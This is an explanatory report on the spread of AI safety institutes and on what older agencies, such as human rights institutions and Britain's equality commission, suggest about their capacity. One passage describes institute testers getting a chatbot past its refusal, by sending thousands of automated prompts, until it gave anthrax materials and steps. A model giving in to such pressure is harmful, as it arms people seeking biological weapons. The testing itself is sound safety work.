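# State agencies that spread faster than their capacity, as precedents for AI safety institutes

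## What AI safety institutes are and why older agencies are compared with them

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom opened the first in November 2023, and by October 2026 about a dozen governments had founded or promised one. A few of these bodies employ large technical teams, but others so far have only a name, a press release and some capacity borrowed from an existing agency.

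Governments have adopted new kinds of agency in quick succession before. Over the past half century, most states have set up an environmental ministry, a national human rights institution (which monitors the government's own conduct and often hears complaints), a data protection authority (which oversees the handling of personal data) and a competition agency (which polices cartels and mergers). Many of these began with few staff, little money or no powers. Researchers have had decades to study what became of them, which is not yet possible for the AI institutes.

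### What the institutes do

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) takes the British, American and Japanese institutes as the pattern and identifies what they had in common. All three were technical institutions inside government, without regulatory powers. Their mandates covered the safety of advanced AI and left the rest of AI policy to others. Their work centred on evaluations, which test a model on a range of tasks to find out what it can do in dangerous areas such as hacking or making chemical and biological weapons.

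A test can resemble an organised attempt at misuse. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report of May 2026, describes four specialists at the British institute trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the model refused to list the ingredients, they ran a program that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually provided both the materials and the steps. The institute passes findings like this to the developer, which tries to fix the fault. The institute's remit also covers risks other than weapons. UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the press release of 2 November 2023, promised tests before and after a model's release, on risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

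This kind of testing needs research because the methods are new. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from a Washington think tank, pointed out that specialists still disagreed about what counts as a "frontier" model or a "secure" system, and about the steps a proper evaluation should follow. In their standards work, institutes can write down methods that work so that others can use them. Araujo and colleagues found that this work varied widely, from the fairly light procedures developed by Japan and the United States to the European Union's standards, which feed into regulation. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the American institute, told CSIS that research, testing and guidance should strengthen one another in a cycle.

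The remaining function is exchange with companies, outside scientists and other governments. On the day the British institute opened, the government already had an agreement with Singapore to build tools together for testing frontier models.

### How an institute differs from a regulator

A regulator can demand documents, order a company to change a product or impose a fine, but a typical AI safety institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported in October 2026 that the British institute sees models before release under voluntary agreements. The same report illustrates how much this access depends on goodwill. In September the institute disclosed that the American developer Anthropic was giving no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October the British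 AI minister announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that this would continue but conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The German case illustrates a serious argument for giving an institute no enforcement powers. Germany's institute began inside two agencies that enforce rules, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), the country's central enforcer of the EU's AI Act. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) worry that developers will withhold confidential details about their models because the Bundesnetzagentur might use them to ask the European Commission to take action against the company. They propose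 that the institute share only general findings with its two hosts and keep what it learns about particular developers to itself. That seems sensible, although the British experience of September suggests that a body without any enforcement powers can be denied access too.

The EU's AI Office evaluates models and represents the EU among the institutes, and it also supervises compliance with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. Most lists of institutes include it, but comparisons need to account for its legal authority, which the others lack.

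### Which governments have founded one

Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions in October 2024, a broad count that included several bodies without "AI safety institute" in their names. More have followed. Australia announced its institute on 25 November 2025, the date on a campaign group's EIN Presswire release, *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025). The government planned to open it in early 2026, according to Lundie's *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute* (2025). Germany's National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided on 8 June 2026 to establish one. Malaysia followed in July, according to *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*.

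The American institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. France now has a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), named in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

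| Date | Body | Host and founding act | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2023 | UK AI Safety Institute (now AI Security Institute) | Science and technology ministry; government announcement that made the Frontier AI Taskforce permanent | UK Government |
| November 2023 | US AI Safety Institute (now Center for AI Standards and Innovation) | NIST, Department of Commerce; executive announcement, with companies still asking Congress for a statute in October 2024 | FedScoop; CSIS |
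| Early 2024 | EU AI Office | EU body with supervisory duties under the AI Act | Araujo and colleagues; Pralle and colleagues |
| February 2024 | Japan AI Safety Institute | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation; new government body | Araujo and colleagues |
| April 2024 | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Federal government; funding announcement | Araujo and colleagues |
| May 2024 | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre; new designation for an existing centre | Araujo and colleagues |
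| May 2024 | South Korean institute | National government; announcement at the AI Seoul Summit | CSIS |
| May 2024 | French AI Evaluation programme (France's institute is now INESIA) | Partnership between two research institutions, LNE and Inria | CSIS; AI Security Institute |
| 25 November 2025 | Australian AI Safety Institute | National government; announcement, with opening planned for early 2026 | EIN Presswire; Lundie |
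| 8 June 2026 | German AI Safety and Security Institute | BSI and Bundesnetzagentur; National Security Council decision, launch on 31 August 2026, permanent legal form still open | Pralle and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Malaysian AI Safety Institute | National government; announcement alongside a national AI action plan | *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO* |

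Most of these dates mark an announcement or an executive decision, and few mark a law. They are dates of nominal adoption, meaning the founding of an agency by law, decree or announcement, regardless of what it can do. The time between nominal adoption and actual work varies. Britain already had a team when it announced its institute, because the taskforce had spent four months hiring. Australia planned to start its institute's work some months after the announcement.

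Which countries belong on the list is also open to dispute. The New York Times report counts China and India among the countries with similar institutes. Araujo and colleagues looked at the Chinese AI Safety Network in 2024 and found little sign of government involvement. They could not tell whether its member organisations would have carried out its projects anyway.

### The international network

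Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched a network of AI safety institutes at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Its founding document, the Seoul Statement, commits the signatories to advancing the science of AI safety together but is vague about how. According to CSIS, the line-up changed before the first meeting, scheduled for San Francisco that November. Germany and Italy had signed the statement but did not become members, while Kenya joined without having signed. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

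The network dropped "safety" and "institutes" from its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and the United Kingdom's role as coordinator. The network had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026. By then it had completed its first guidance document, written for independent evaluators. The document covers how to define what a test is for, how to keep settings and scoring comparable between tests, how to draw out everything a model can do, and what to log.

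Membership in the international network of AI safety institutes doesn't reliably show which countries have an institute. Australia was a member for a year before it announced one. Kenya joined without one, and CSIS read its inclusion as a sign that it might create one. Germany has an institute but was not among the ten members in July.

### One name, unequal bodies

The British institute has roughly 100 employees, according to the New York Times report, and far more money than its American counterpart. Germany's institute started as what its government calls a virtual institution. Just after the launch, Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, observed that many questions that will decide what it can accomplish were still open. In Malaysia even the label is unsettled. The government announced a Malaysian AI Safety Institute and, on the same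 day, gave a new national company, AI Malaysia Berhad, the role of "national AI Security Institute". Singapore gave the name to an existing centre, and Araujo and colleagues could not establish whether the centre's work changed as a result.

So the name is a poor guide to the body behind it. A track record would normally make up for this, but the oldest institute only turns three in November 2026. The history of these institutes is therefore too short to show whether, for example, the Malaysian institute will be running serious tests of its own in 2036.

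One response is to look for an older agency that resembles them. CSIS chose the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars. Most manufacturers in the United States take part willingly and use the results in their advertising, and CSIS hoped that AI developers might one day treat an institute's tests the same way. The example helps show what success could look like, but it is weak evidence about what will probably happen. It is a single agency in a rich country, and CSIS selected it because it worked, whereas a forecast must also account for agencies that failed.

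### Diffusion, decoupling, reference classes and base rates

Four ideas from social science and forecasting are necessary for using older agencies properly.

Diffusion is the spread of a policy or institution in which one country's adoption changes the chance that others adopt it. For example, one household on a street installs solar panels, the neighbours ask how its electricity bill changed, and two more households then install them. If every household had bought panels in the same month because of the same subsidy, the street would look the same, but there would have been no diffusion.

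The AI institutes seem to have spread both by imitation and because governments were reacting to the same events. The British example clearly mattered, since Bitkom, a German industry association, urged the government to follow it as closely as possible, as The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* reported. But Wählisch connects the wider German interest in an institute to a public debate about whether criminals or hostile states could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to attack the country's financial system, and that worry did not depend on the existence of a British institute.

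Decoupling is a lasting gap between a formal structure and what happens in practice, or between the practice and its intended result. A restaurant has the first kind if a notice in the kitchen tells staff to wash their hands but there is no soap at the sink. It has the second kind if everyone washes their hands but customers still fall ill because the chicken is undercooked. Similarly, an AI safety institute might never test a model, or it might test many models carefully without making anybody safer.

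A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one for their outcomes to inform a forecast. Someone planning a new kitchen can estimate how long the job will take from the builder's schedule, or from how long it took in a reference class of twenty comparable homes.

The base rate is the share of cases in a reference class that had a given outcome within a given time. If six of the twenty kitchens were still unfinished a month after the promised date, the base rate for an overrun of more than a month is 30%. That is a reasonable starting estimate for the new kitchen, before anyone considers how it differs from the others.

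The base rate depends on the choice of class. Suppose the new kitchen is in an old house, as were eight of the twenty, and five of those eight ran late. The base rate is then 5/8, or about 63%. The narrower class is a closer match, but it has only eight cases, and a different outcome in one of them would shift the rate by more than ten percentage points. The same trade-off applies to agencies. A class of "all new government bodies" would be huge and nearly useless, while a class of "technical bodies that test products from a few powerful companies under voluntary agreements" might have almost no members.

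### Why these four kinds of agency

Environmental ministries, national human rights institutions, data protection authorities and competition agencies fall between those extremes. Each kind spread widely under an international model of what a proper state should have. Environmental ministries multiplied after the United Nations conference on the human environment in Stockholm in 1972. Human rights institutions got a written template in 1993, when the UN General Assembly endorsed the Paris Principles, which set minimum standards for such bodies. Data protection authorities developed around European rules, including a Council of Europe convention of 1981 and later EU law. Competition agencies spread quickly in the 1990s with encouragement from international economic organisations. The AI institutes have had a similar model on a smaller scale, with a British prototype, a statement signed at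 a summit and a network to belong to.

All four kinds of agency also qualify by age. They have existed in large numbers for decades, long enough for an agency that started with little or no capacity to have gained it, never gained it, or gained it and lost it. They are chosen for how they spread rather than how well they turned out. This helps avoid the weakness in the car-safety comparison, though perhaps not completely, since scholars may have paid more attention to the kinds of agency that ended up mattering.

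These older agencies are only candidate precedents. They differ most clearly from AI safety institutes in their formal powers, meaning what the law allows them to do. Data protection authorities and competition agencies usually exist to enforce a statute, often against thousands of firms, whereas a typical AI safety institute enforces nothing and depends on a handful of developers for access. Human rights institutions, many of which can investigate and recommend but not compel, have more similar powers but differ more in almost every other respect. Comparing four kinds of agency helps with this problem. If weak beginnings led to much the same range of outcomes in all four, despite their different jobs and powers, the result would be harder to attribute to the peculiarities of environmental politics or competition law.

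## Telling an agency's existence from its capacity

A forecast needs an outcome defined in advance. For example, forecasters could ask whether the Malaysian institute will employ twenty technical staff and publish five tests of its own by July 2036. The numbers are arbitrary, but they let two people agree on the answer, which they might not if the question were whether the institute will matter in ten years. Older agencies need to be judged by equally specific measures, because a ministry that a historian calls weak until the 1990s might have had no staff, no legal authority, or plenty of both but no results.

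### Four things to record separately

Dates and documents show whether a state has nominally adopted an agency, and the law sets out the agency's formal powers. Its capacity is harder to determine. *Why Who Does What Matters* (Hyman and Kovacic, 2014), an article on the organisation of the US federal government, defines capacity as the "critical mass of human talent and supporting resources" that an agency needs to perform its assigned functions well. *Interrogating Form and Function* (Linos and Pegram, 2015) applies this definition to national human rights institutions and distinguishes capacity from what it calls capability, which includes an agency's statutory powers and structure.

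Capacity under this definition is relative to an agency's "assigned functions", so an agency can gain capacity by losing duties. A staff of forty may be enough for an advisory council but far too small for an agency that has to hear ten thousand complaints a year.

Output is what the agency does with its people, money and powers, such as closing an investigation or testing a model. *Is Administrative Capacity a Useful Concept?*, a review of how scholars use the term, describes capacity as an unseen trait that often serves as a stand-in for performance. A forecaster who infers an agency's capacity from the cases it wins cannot then use that capacity to explain the wins, even though winning presumably requires it. Williams (2020), in *Beyond State Capacity*, adds that capacity is only a hypothetical potential, which usually differs from what a bureaucracy actually does.

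Formal powers deserve their own entry because they seem to affect how well an agency works. *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (2017) reports that formal safeguards contribute greatly to the effectiveness of human rights institutions, even under authoritarian governments. But the existence of a statute is poor evidence that anyone is using it.

| What to record | Usable indicator | Likely source | How it misleads |
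|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal adoption | Date and type of founding act | Official gazette, press release | The name may go to a body that already exists |
| Formal powers | Powers in force, with later repeals | Founding statute and amendments | An agency may hold a power for years without using it |
| Capacity (people) | Filled posts, by skill | Annual reports, auditors' reports | Authorised posts include vacancies; headcounts may omit contractors |
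| Capacity (money) | Actual spending after inflation | Audited accounts | Announced sums may cover several years; spending includes severance pay and rent |
| Output | Completed cases or tests; decisions that changed as a result | Annual reports, court records, people outside the agency | A simple count treats a leaflet and a lawsuit alike |

### When the clock starts

How long an agency takes to become competent depends on which founding date one counts from. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces equality law and is also a national human rights institution, formally came into existence on 18 April 2006. It took up its powers about seventeen and a half months later, on 1 October 2007, according to the National Audit Office's *Report of the Comptroller and Auditor General to the House of Commons* (2009).

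Suppose a researcher wants to know how long the Commission took to reach its planned size. The plan was for 525 staff, and BBC News reported that the Commission opened 140 short. An official assessment of its first decade, the UK Government's *EHRC tailored review, November 2018* (2018), puts its staff at 530 in 2010. If the middle of that year counts as the date when it reached the plan, the lag comes out as follows:

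- from legal existence, April 2006 to June 2010: about 50 months
- from the start of operations, October 2007 to June 2010: 33 months

The first lag is 50% longer than the second, though both measure the same event at the same agency. If the outcome is "reaches its planned size within three years", the Commission achieves it counting from the operating date but not from the legal date. Agencies usually exist in law before they open, so counting from the legal date tends to make all of them look slower, and the errors will not cancel out across a reference class.

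Using only the operating date would be worse, though, because it would drop every agency that a government founded but never opened, and a forecast has to include those failures. It's better to keep both dates, using the legal one to check whether an agency ever started and the operating one to measure how fast it grew.

A new agency may also inherit staff and work from predecessors. The Commission took over the work of three older bodies, which dealt with race, disability and sex equality, along with some of their staff. Britain's AI institute similarly inherited the team of the taskforce that preceded it. Recording either agency as starting from nothing would exaggerate how quickly new agencies develop.

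### The Equality and Human Rights Commission

The Commission kept its name and statute while losing most of its budget and staff. It still exists twenty years after its founding, and UK Parliament's *Work of the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC)* (2026) lists committee scrutiny dating from 18 May 2026. A dataset that tracked only whether the agency existed on paper would have recorded no change over those twenty years.

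The Commission's formal powers shrank somewhat. Auditors had withheld a clean opinion on its early accounts, and a 2011 review recommended keeping the Commission but reforming it heavily. It lost its grants budget, its helpline, its duty to promote good relations and its power to arrange conciliation outside the workplace. A proposal to repeal its general duty failed after a vote in the House of Lords. The Commission could still investigate breaches of equality law, issue unlawful act notices and bring judicial reviews. The UK Government reviewers of 2018 thought these powers appropriate but the results disappointing, and they advised against considering new powers until the Commission was more effective.

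The Commission had less capacity than planned from the day it opened. Only 10 of 25 planned directors were in post, according to UK Parliament's *Report on Equality and Human Rights Commission published* (2010). An organisation chart would have shown all 25 posts, whether or not they were filled. The Commission had 385 staff in total, which was 140 fewer than planned, or 73% of the planned workforce.

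Not all of the start-up money bought capacity, either. Shifrin (2010) put the cost of setting up the Commission at almost £39 million, of which £11 million, more than a quarter, went to staff who left the older bodies under an early exit scheme. A parliamentary committee complained that some of them had valuable skills. The Commission then re-engaged seven former senior employees who had taken severance, and the National Audit Office qualified its accounts because it had done so without Treasury authority.

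The first row of figures below comes from the Equality and Human Rights Commission's opening accounts. The figures since 2020 come from its *Annual report and accounts 2024-2025* (2025), which excludes depreciation from spending.

| Year | Budget or grant (£m) | Net spending (£m) | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2006 to March 2008 | 50.9 (grant received) | 52.9 | 385 at opening | Equality and Human Rights Commission; BBC News |
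| 2007–08 | 70.3 (peak budget) | | | UK Government |
| 2010 | | | 530 | UK Government |
| 2018 | 18.3 | | 179 | UK Government |
| 2019–20 | 17.6 (planned) | | | UK Government |
| 2020–21 | | 16.84 | | Equality and Human Rights Commission |
| 2021–22 | | 16.70 | | Equality and Human Rights Commission |
| 2022–23 | | 17.59 | | Equality and Human Rights Commission |
| 2023–24 | 17.10 | 17.81 | about 204 full-time equivalent | Equality and Human Rights Commission |
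| 2024–25 | 17.85 | 17.27 | 200 people, 189 full-time equivalent | Equality and Human Rights Commission |
| 2025–26 | 17.16 | | | Equality and Human Rights Commission |

On these figures, the budget fell by 74% between its peak and 2018, and the number of staff fell by two-thirds between 2010 and 2018. Neither percentage is safe to use as it stands. The peak budget of £70.3 million for one year is hard to reconcile with a grant of £50.9 million over almost two years, and the two figures may well not measure the same thing, so they don't belong in one series. The fall in staff probably overstates the loss of capacity, because the Commission had fewer duties by 2018. Local Government Lawyer's *More than 100 jobs to go at Equality and Human Rights Commission* reported a plan to go from 257 posts to about 150, but the count excluded helpline staff. The helpline continued under a contractor, which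 was answering around 3,000 calls a month by 2018.

The recent figures, by contrast, understate the decline in funding, because annual spending stayed between £16.7 million and £17.8 million while prices rose. A financial review in 2012 concluded that the Commission needed £17.1 million a year for its basic statutory functions. The Commission calculates that this would be £24.2 million now, so the £17.5 million it received at the start of 2024–25 covered about 72% of the old minimum. By 2018 the Commission no longer accepted that minimum and wanted a budget around 30% larger.

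An agency can have money without having turned it into capacity. The 2018 reviewers noted repeated underspends of more than £1 million, which the Commission attributed to its restructuring and poor forecasting, among other things. In 2024–25 it again spent about £0.6 million less than its final budget, partly because it had left posts empty to avoid overspending.

The Commission published 64 documents in the year to June 2018, 47 of them meant mainly to provide information. The outsiders whom the reviewers interviewed questioned how far the Commission's work led to tangible results, but not the volume of it. In a survey of more than 500 stakeholders, 74% saw the Commission as a provider of information and 47% saw it as an enforcer.

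The changes an agency brings about may be a better measure of its capacity than the number of its publications, which would reflect almost none of what the Commission did in one Scottish case. A hospital had kept a British Sign Language user for seven days without sign language support. The Commission intervened, and the health board settled with the patient. Follow-up research found that other boards lacked adequate policies, so the Commission went to NHS Scotland, whose chief executive then required every board to draw up an action plan.

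Output can also rise without extra money. The Commission completed 27 legal cases in 2016/17 and 45 the following year, while its budget was still falling.

Some results are harder to classify. In its 2024–25 report, the Equality and Human Rights Commission says it checked 97 local authorities for compliance with their equality duties. About 16% were doing well and 25% fell below expectations. The Commission pursued the 25 worst performers and says the number of non-compliant authorities gradually fell to zero. The authorities did change what they were doing, but the evidence is the Commission's own, and compliance largely meant publishing information and setting objectives. The previous check was in 2012, and standards appeared to have slipped a long way since. The gap between checks coincides with the lean years, but that doesn't prove that a shortage of money caused it.

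### Small budgets and symbolic agencies

The cuts alone do not show whether British governments wanted a commission in name only. Linos and Pegram discuss human rights institutions that governments may have designed to fail, but they also point to many that hostile coalitions dismantled or undermined because they were too effective. A small budget is consistent with either history, and also with indifference. Future Governance Forum's *Vital institutions 01* (2026) lists austerity among the causes of the Commission's recent difficulties, and general cuts to public spending reveal little about a government's opinion of any one agency.

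Staff numbers are an especially weak sign of whether an agency was founded for show in its first years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of agencies founded for show have fewer than ten staff after a year, and that 80% of sincerely founded ones do too, because recruitment is slow. If an observer thinks the two kinds are equally likely, learning that a one-year-old agency has fewer than ten staff raises the probability that it is a sham from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. Suppose that by the eighth year 70% of the shams are still that small, against 20% of the others. The same finding would then raise the probability from 50% to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2), or 78%.

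Even decades after its founding, an agency may be tiny because a sincere government has little money. But poverty is an unlikely explanation if other agencies in the same country are much larger, for example if the tourism board has three hundred staff and the human rights institution has eight. Particular decisions are better evidence of motive, such as when a minister refuses to fill posts that parliament has funded, or takes away a power soon after the agency first uses it.

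### Facts to collect for any agency

1. The date and type of the founding act, and any older body that supplied staff.
2. The date when the agency began work, or a note that it never did.
3. Its powers at founding, each later addition or repeal, and the first recorded use of each.
4. Filled posts in each year, with technical specialists counted separately and contractors noted.
5. Actual spending in each year, adjusted for inflation and without severance or other one-off costs.
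6. Duties gained or lost, and any independent estimate of what the remaining ones cost.
7. Staff and spending at a comparable agency of the same government.
8. Work completed in each year, with a few examples of decisions that changed because of it, preferably confirmed by someone outside the agency.

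## Why governments create agencies they do not equip

A government can benefit from founding an agency even if the agency never does any work. Founding one may satisfy a lender or quiet critics at home, and it costs far less than hiring hundreds of inspectors. Social scientists disagree about which benefits matter most, and this affects forecasts because each explanation implies a different future for the agency.

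### Copying an approved model

World polity theory is the sociological view that states copy globally approved models of what a modern state should have, whether or not they need them or can run them. It grew out of research on organisations in general. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, noted that many organisations don't operate the way their organisation charts suggest, and argued that a formal structure can be useful for reasons unrelated to the work. For example, people expect a respectable company to have a safety department, so having one makes a company look prudent and helps it attract support, and even a company with very few accidents looks negligent without one.

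Structures built to meet expectations can get in the way of the work, and close inspection would reveal this. Organisations therefore tend to keep the structure, let staff work as they see fit and avoid inspection. Outsiders often go along with this because taking credentials at face value is easier than checking them. The arrangement lasts best where results are hard to judge. Customers can inspect a car and reject it, but, as Meyer and Rowan remark, it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. The output of most ministries is similarly hard to judge.

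If Meyer and Rowan are right, a ceremonial agency should survive for a long time, since its survival depends on having the proper form, and it should publish little about its results. However, they took no position on whether such organisations are ineffective overall. They noticed that people who commit to the ceremony often also commit to making things work "backstage". Their paper was theoretical, with examples mostly from American schools, hospitals and firms, so it offers hypotheses about ministries but hardly any evidence.

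Twenty years later, in *World Society and the Nation-State*, Meyer, Boli and colleagues (1997) extended the idea to whole countries. They imagined the discovery of an unknown island society and predicted that, whatever its history, it would soon have the usual ministries, a census in the standard categories and a constitution promising more than the state could deliver. It would find it much easier to create an education ministry than to build schools, and would respond to failed plans mainly by making more plans.

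Their evidence is that countries in different circumstances resemble one another. Women's university enrolment grew rapidly everywhere at about the same time, although theories based on local economies or religions would have predicted large differences. In the 1950s, UNESCO's statisticians wanted comparable figures, so they reported enrolment for six years of primary school and two three-year stages of secondary school. Many countries later organised their schools that way, generally without investigating whether it suited them.

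### Finnemore's study of science agencies

Similarity alone can't show why governments adopted something. In *International organizations as teachers of norms*, Finnemore (1993) studied the bureaucracies that plan and coordinate a country's scientific research, a kind of agency for which need is easier to assess. She noted that most explanations for a new state body begin with domestic conditions that create a need for it. If need were the only cause, countries with hardly any research to coordinate should seldom have founded such a bureaucracy. Finnemore argued that socialisation and conformity with international norms can also lead a state to change its structure.

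In her account of this case, UNESCO taught governments that a modern state ought to have a science policy and a body to run it. STEPS Centre's *UNESCO Regional Centres for Science and Technology* describes how it began by sending an expert on a short mission to assess a country's situation and identify problems for research. UNESCO's argument also seems to have mattered. According to Meyer and colleagues, its efforts to promote science did not spread until people came to see science policy as crucial to national development.

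Governments could still have founded these agencies in response to need, since a country with hardly any scientists arguably needs a science agency more than a country with thousands, because it has to build everything from scratch. A science agency in a country with little research is evidence against the idea that the government was reacting to existing research, but not against the idea that it hoped to create some. Finnemore asked why states founded these agencies, so her answer doesn't show how many of them went on to influence any research.

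### Aid, competition, learning and domestic demand

Lenders and donors can ask a government to create an agency. Even a government that only wants to look modern may receive money for doing so. *The World Polity and Political Culture* observes that foreign aid, loans and credit may flow quickly to developing countries that conform. If money is the motive, the government will probably found the agency shortly before a payment or a treaty deadline. How the agency then develops should depend on the conditions attached to the money. A lender that checks only whether parliament has passed the law may get nothing more, while one that pays for staff and keeps checking for ten years may get a competent agency, though perhaps only until the money stops.

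Governments also compete for trade and investment, and one may found a competition agency because investors seem to like a neighboring country's. Investors are harder to satisfy than diplomats because they have to deal with the agency and soon learn whether it responds to them. The services they use should therefore improve. But competition for investment can also keep an agency weak if ministers think that companies prefer to invest where regulators are lenient.

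A third possibility is that officials are learning from an agency that has worked elsewhere and want the same results. If they are learning, they should also study its failures, adapt the design and pay for whatever made the original effective. In practice, learning is hard to distinguish from copying for appearances. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that organisations often become alike because each is trying to deal rationally with uncertainty. A government that does not know what works may sensibly copy a respected neighbour, including the parts that don't matter.

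Demand at home may come from a campaign or follow a disaster. An agency founded this way will probably start with some real capacity, because the people who demanded it will notice if it does nothing. Whether it keeps that capacity is less certain. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui 2005) reviews a similar theory about treaties and points out that, on that theory, compliance depends on which groups are mobilised at home, which changes over time and is hard to predict. Public attention may well fade sooner than the hostility of the firms that the agency regulates. An agency with real powers could therefore be more exposed to later cuts than a ceremonial one that nobody has reason to attack.

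Some governments sincerely want a working agency but can't yet afford one or find people to run it. Their agencies should grow as money and skills become available.

### Two kinds of decoupling

An unequipped agency is only one kind of failure. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguish policy–practice decoupling, a gap between formal policy and practice, from means–ends decoupling, a gap between practice and its intended result.

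Hiring more staff can enable an agency to do the work it promised but still not achieve the purpose of that work. A food safety agency with two inspectors can't make the 5,000 restaurant visits it promises each year. With forty more inspectors, it might make them all and still miss the few suppliers who cause most of the food poisoning.

Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling is becoming more common because funders and auditors increasingly demand proof that organisations do what they have promised. Such demands can force an agency to hire people and start working, but they also favour whatever is easy to count, such as visits. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's checks on local authorities carried this risk, since compliance largely meant publishing information and setting objectives. Meyer and Rowan had already described hospitals that define their task as treating patients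 rather than curing them and try to ignore their cure rates.

A forecast needs a separate prediction for each kind of decoupling. Money can turn an agency that exists mainly on paper into a busy one within a few years, but it may do nothing about means–ends decoupling, where an agency does its work without achieving its purpose. Even the staff may not recognise that problem.

### How imitation can sustain failure

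The pessimistic account comes from research on development aid. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2013) uses the term "isomorphic mimicry" for adopting the outward form of working institutions to hide a lack of function. The term borrows from biology, where a harmless snake may be safer if it looks venomous. Similarly, a ministry that looks reformed can keep its funding and avoid awkward questions. A manager who tries to make the ministry work takes a risk and may gain nothing, because the donors were already satisfied.

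"Looking Like a State" describes a second mechanism, "premature load bearing", in which outsiders give a young organisation tasks that would strain an experienced one. For example, a new agency with twelve staff might have to enforce a law copied from a country where four hundred people enforce it. The agency fails, and the politicians who supported the reform lose credibility.

To show how slowly states improve, Pritchett and his co-authors project recent rates of progress forward. At those rates, countries such as Haiti or Liberia would need many decades to reach India's level of administrative capability, and millennia to reach Singapore's. A projection that long mostly reflects recent progress close to zero. It doesn't establish that imitation was the cause, since war and poverty could have had the same effect. To separate these causes, one would want to compare these countries with similar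 ones that had not copied foreign institutions, but hardly any exist if world polity theory is right.

### Empty promises that activists can use

On the optimistic account, a hollow commitment can become real because somebody takes it seriously. The best-known statistical evidence concerns treaties. Ratifying a human rights treaty is like founding a shell agency in that it is easy, wins approval and often has no enforcement behind it. Guatemala, for example, had ratified all six main UN human rights treaties by 1992, but violations there became extreme in 1994 and 1995.

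Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui rated how far each of 153 states repressed its citizens each year from 1976 to 1999, on a five-point scale. They based the ratings mainly on US State Department reports. They estimated how the rating varied with the number of treaties the state had ratified and the number of international non-governmental organisations its citizens belonged to, controlling for income, trade, population, democracy and past repression. The percentages below are the model's estimates of how likely an otherwise average state was to practise "widespread" repression, the middle level of the scale.

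| Type of state | No treaties ratified | All six ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy, no links to international organisations | 32% | 46% |
| Autocracy, strong links | 24% | 37% |
| Democracy, no links | 21% | 33% |
| Democracy, strong links | 14% | 26% |

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that ratifying human rights treaties was associated with more repression, and links to international organisations with less. They conclude that ratifying can shield a government from criticism, but that the treaties also give activists an accepted standard they can use to press governments everywhere.

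The finding that treaties do harm is less certain. When the model allowed for differences between years, the estimated effect fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also could not tell whether ratification encouraged repression or whether the governments that ratified were already becoming more repressive. To check whether ratification merely attracted more scrutiny, they compared State Department reports on torture from before and after states ratified the Convention against Torture. They found no systematic change, but in their figures the reports on 11 of 14 countries were longer three years after ratification than three years before. Reports may have been getting longer for every country, which is another reason to prefer the estimate that allows for differences between years.

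The benefit of international links held up in every version of the model, but this doesn't show that activists made use of their own government's empty promise. The model estimates separate effects for treaties and links, and doesn't test whether links help more in countries that have ratified the treaties. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui think international organisations influence countries whether or not those countries have ratified them. So the study supports the view that outside pressure improves government behaviour, but offers much less support for the idea that a shell agency makes that pressure more effective.

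### Recoupling from inside

Recoupling happens when a structure founded for show later begins to do its stated work. *From Ritual to Reality* (Tilcsik, 2010) describes one case, a government agency in a post-communist country whose leaders adopted a formal budgeting system for show but kept allocating money in their own way. To keep up the appearance, the agency needed staff who understood the system. These staff believed in it, and as they gained influence, the agency began to budget by the rules.

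In *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), Hallett describes an American primary school that had long claimed to hold teachers accountable while leaving them alone in their classrooms. A new principal started to enforce the official policy. The teachers lost routines they had relied on, which led to turmoil and open conflict. Closing the gap between policy and practice therefore doesn't necessarily make an organisation better at its job, at least not at first.

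These studies show that recoupling is possible and plausibly explain how it works. They can't show how common it is, because each follows one organisation where it occurred.

Outsiders may also help get an agency working. Meyer and colleagues observe that new environmental agencies encourage the growth of engineering firms and activist groups, which could later press the agency to do more. Hironaka, in *Greening the Globe*, compares social change to a swarm of bees, in which no single sting does much but all of them together can be deadly. On this view, an agency may start working because journalists, scientists and consumers all happen to be pushing for the same change. The original founding would then deserve little of the credit, since the same pressure might have produced a working agency without it.

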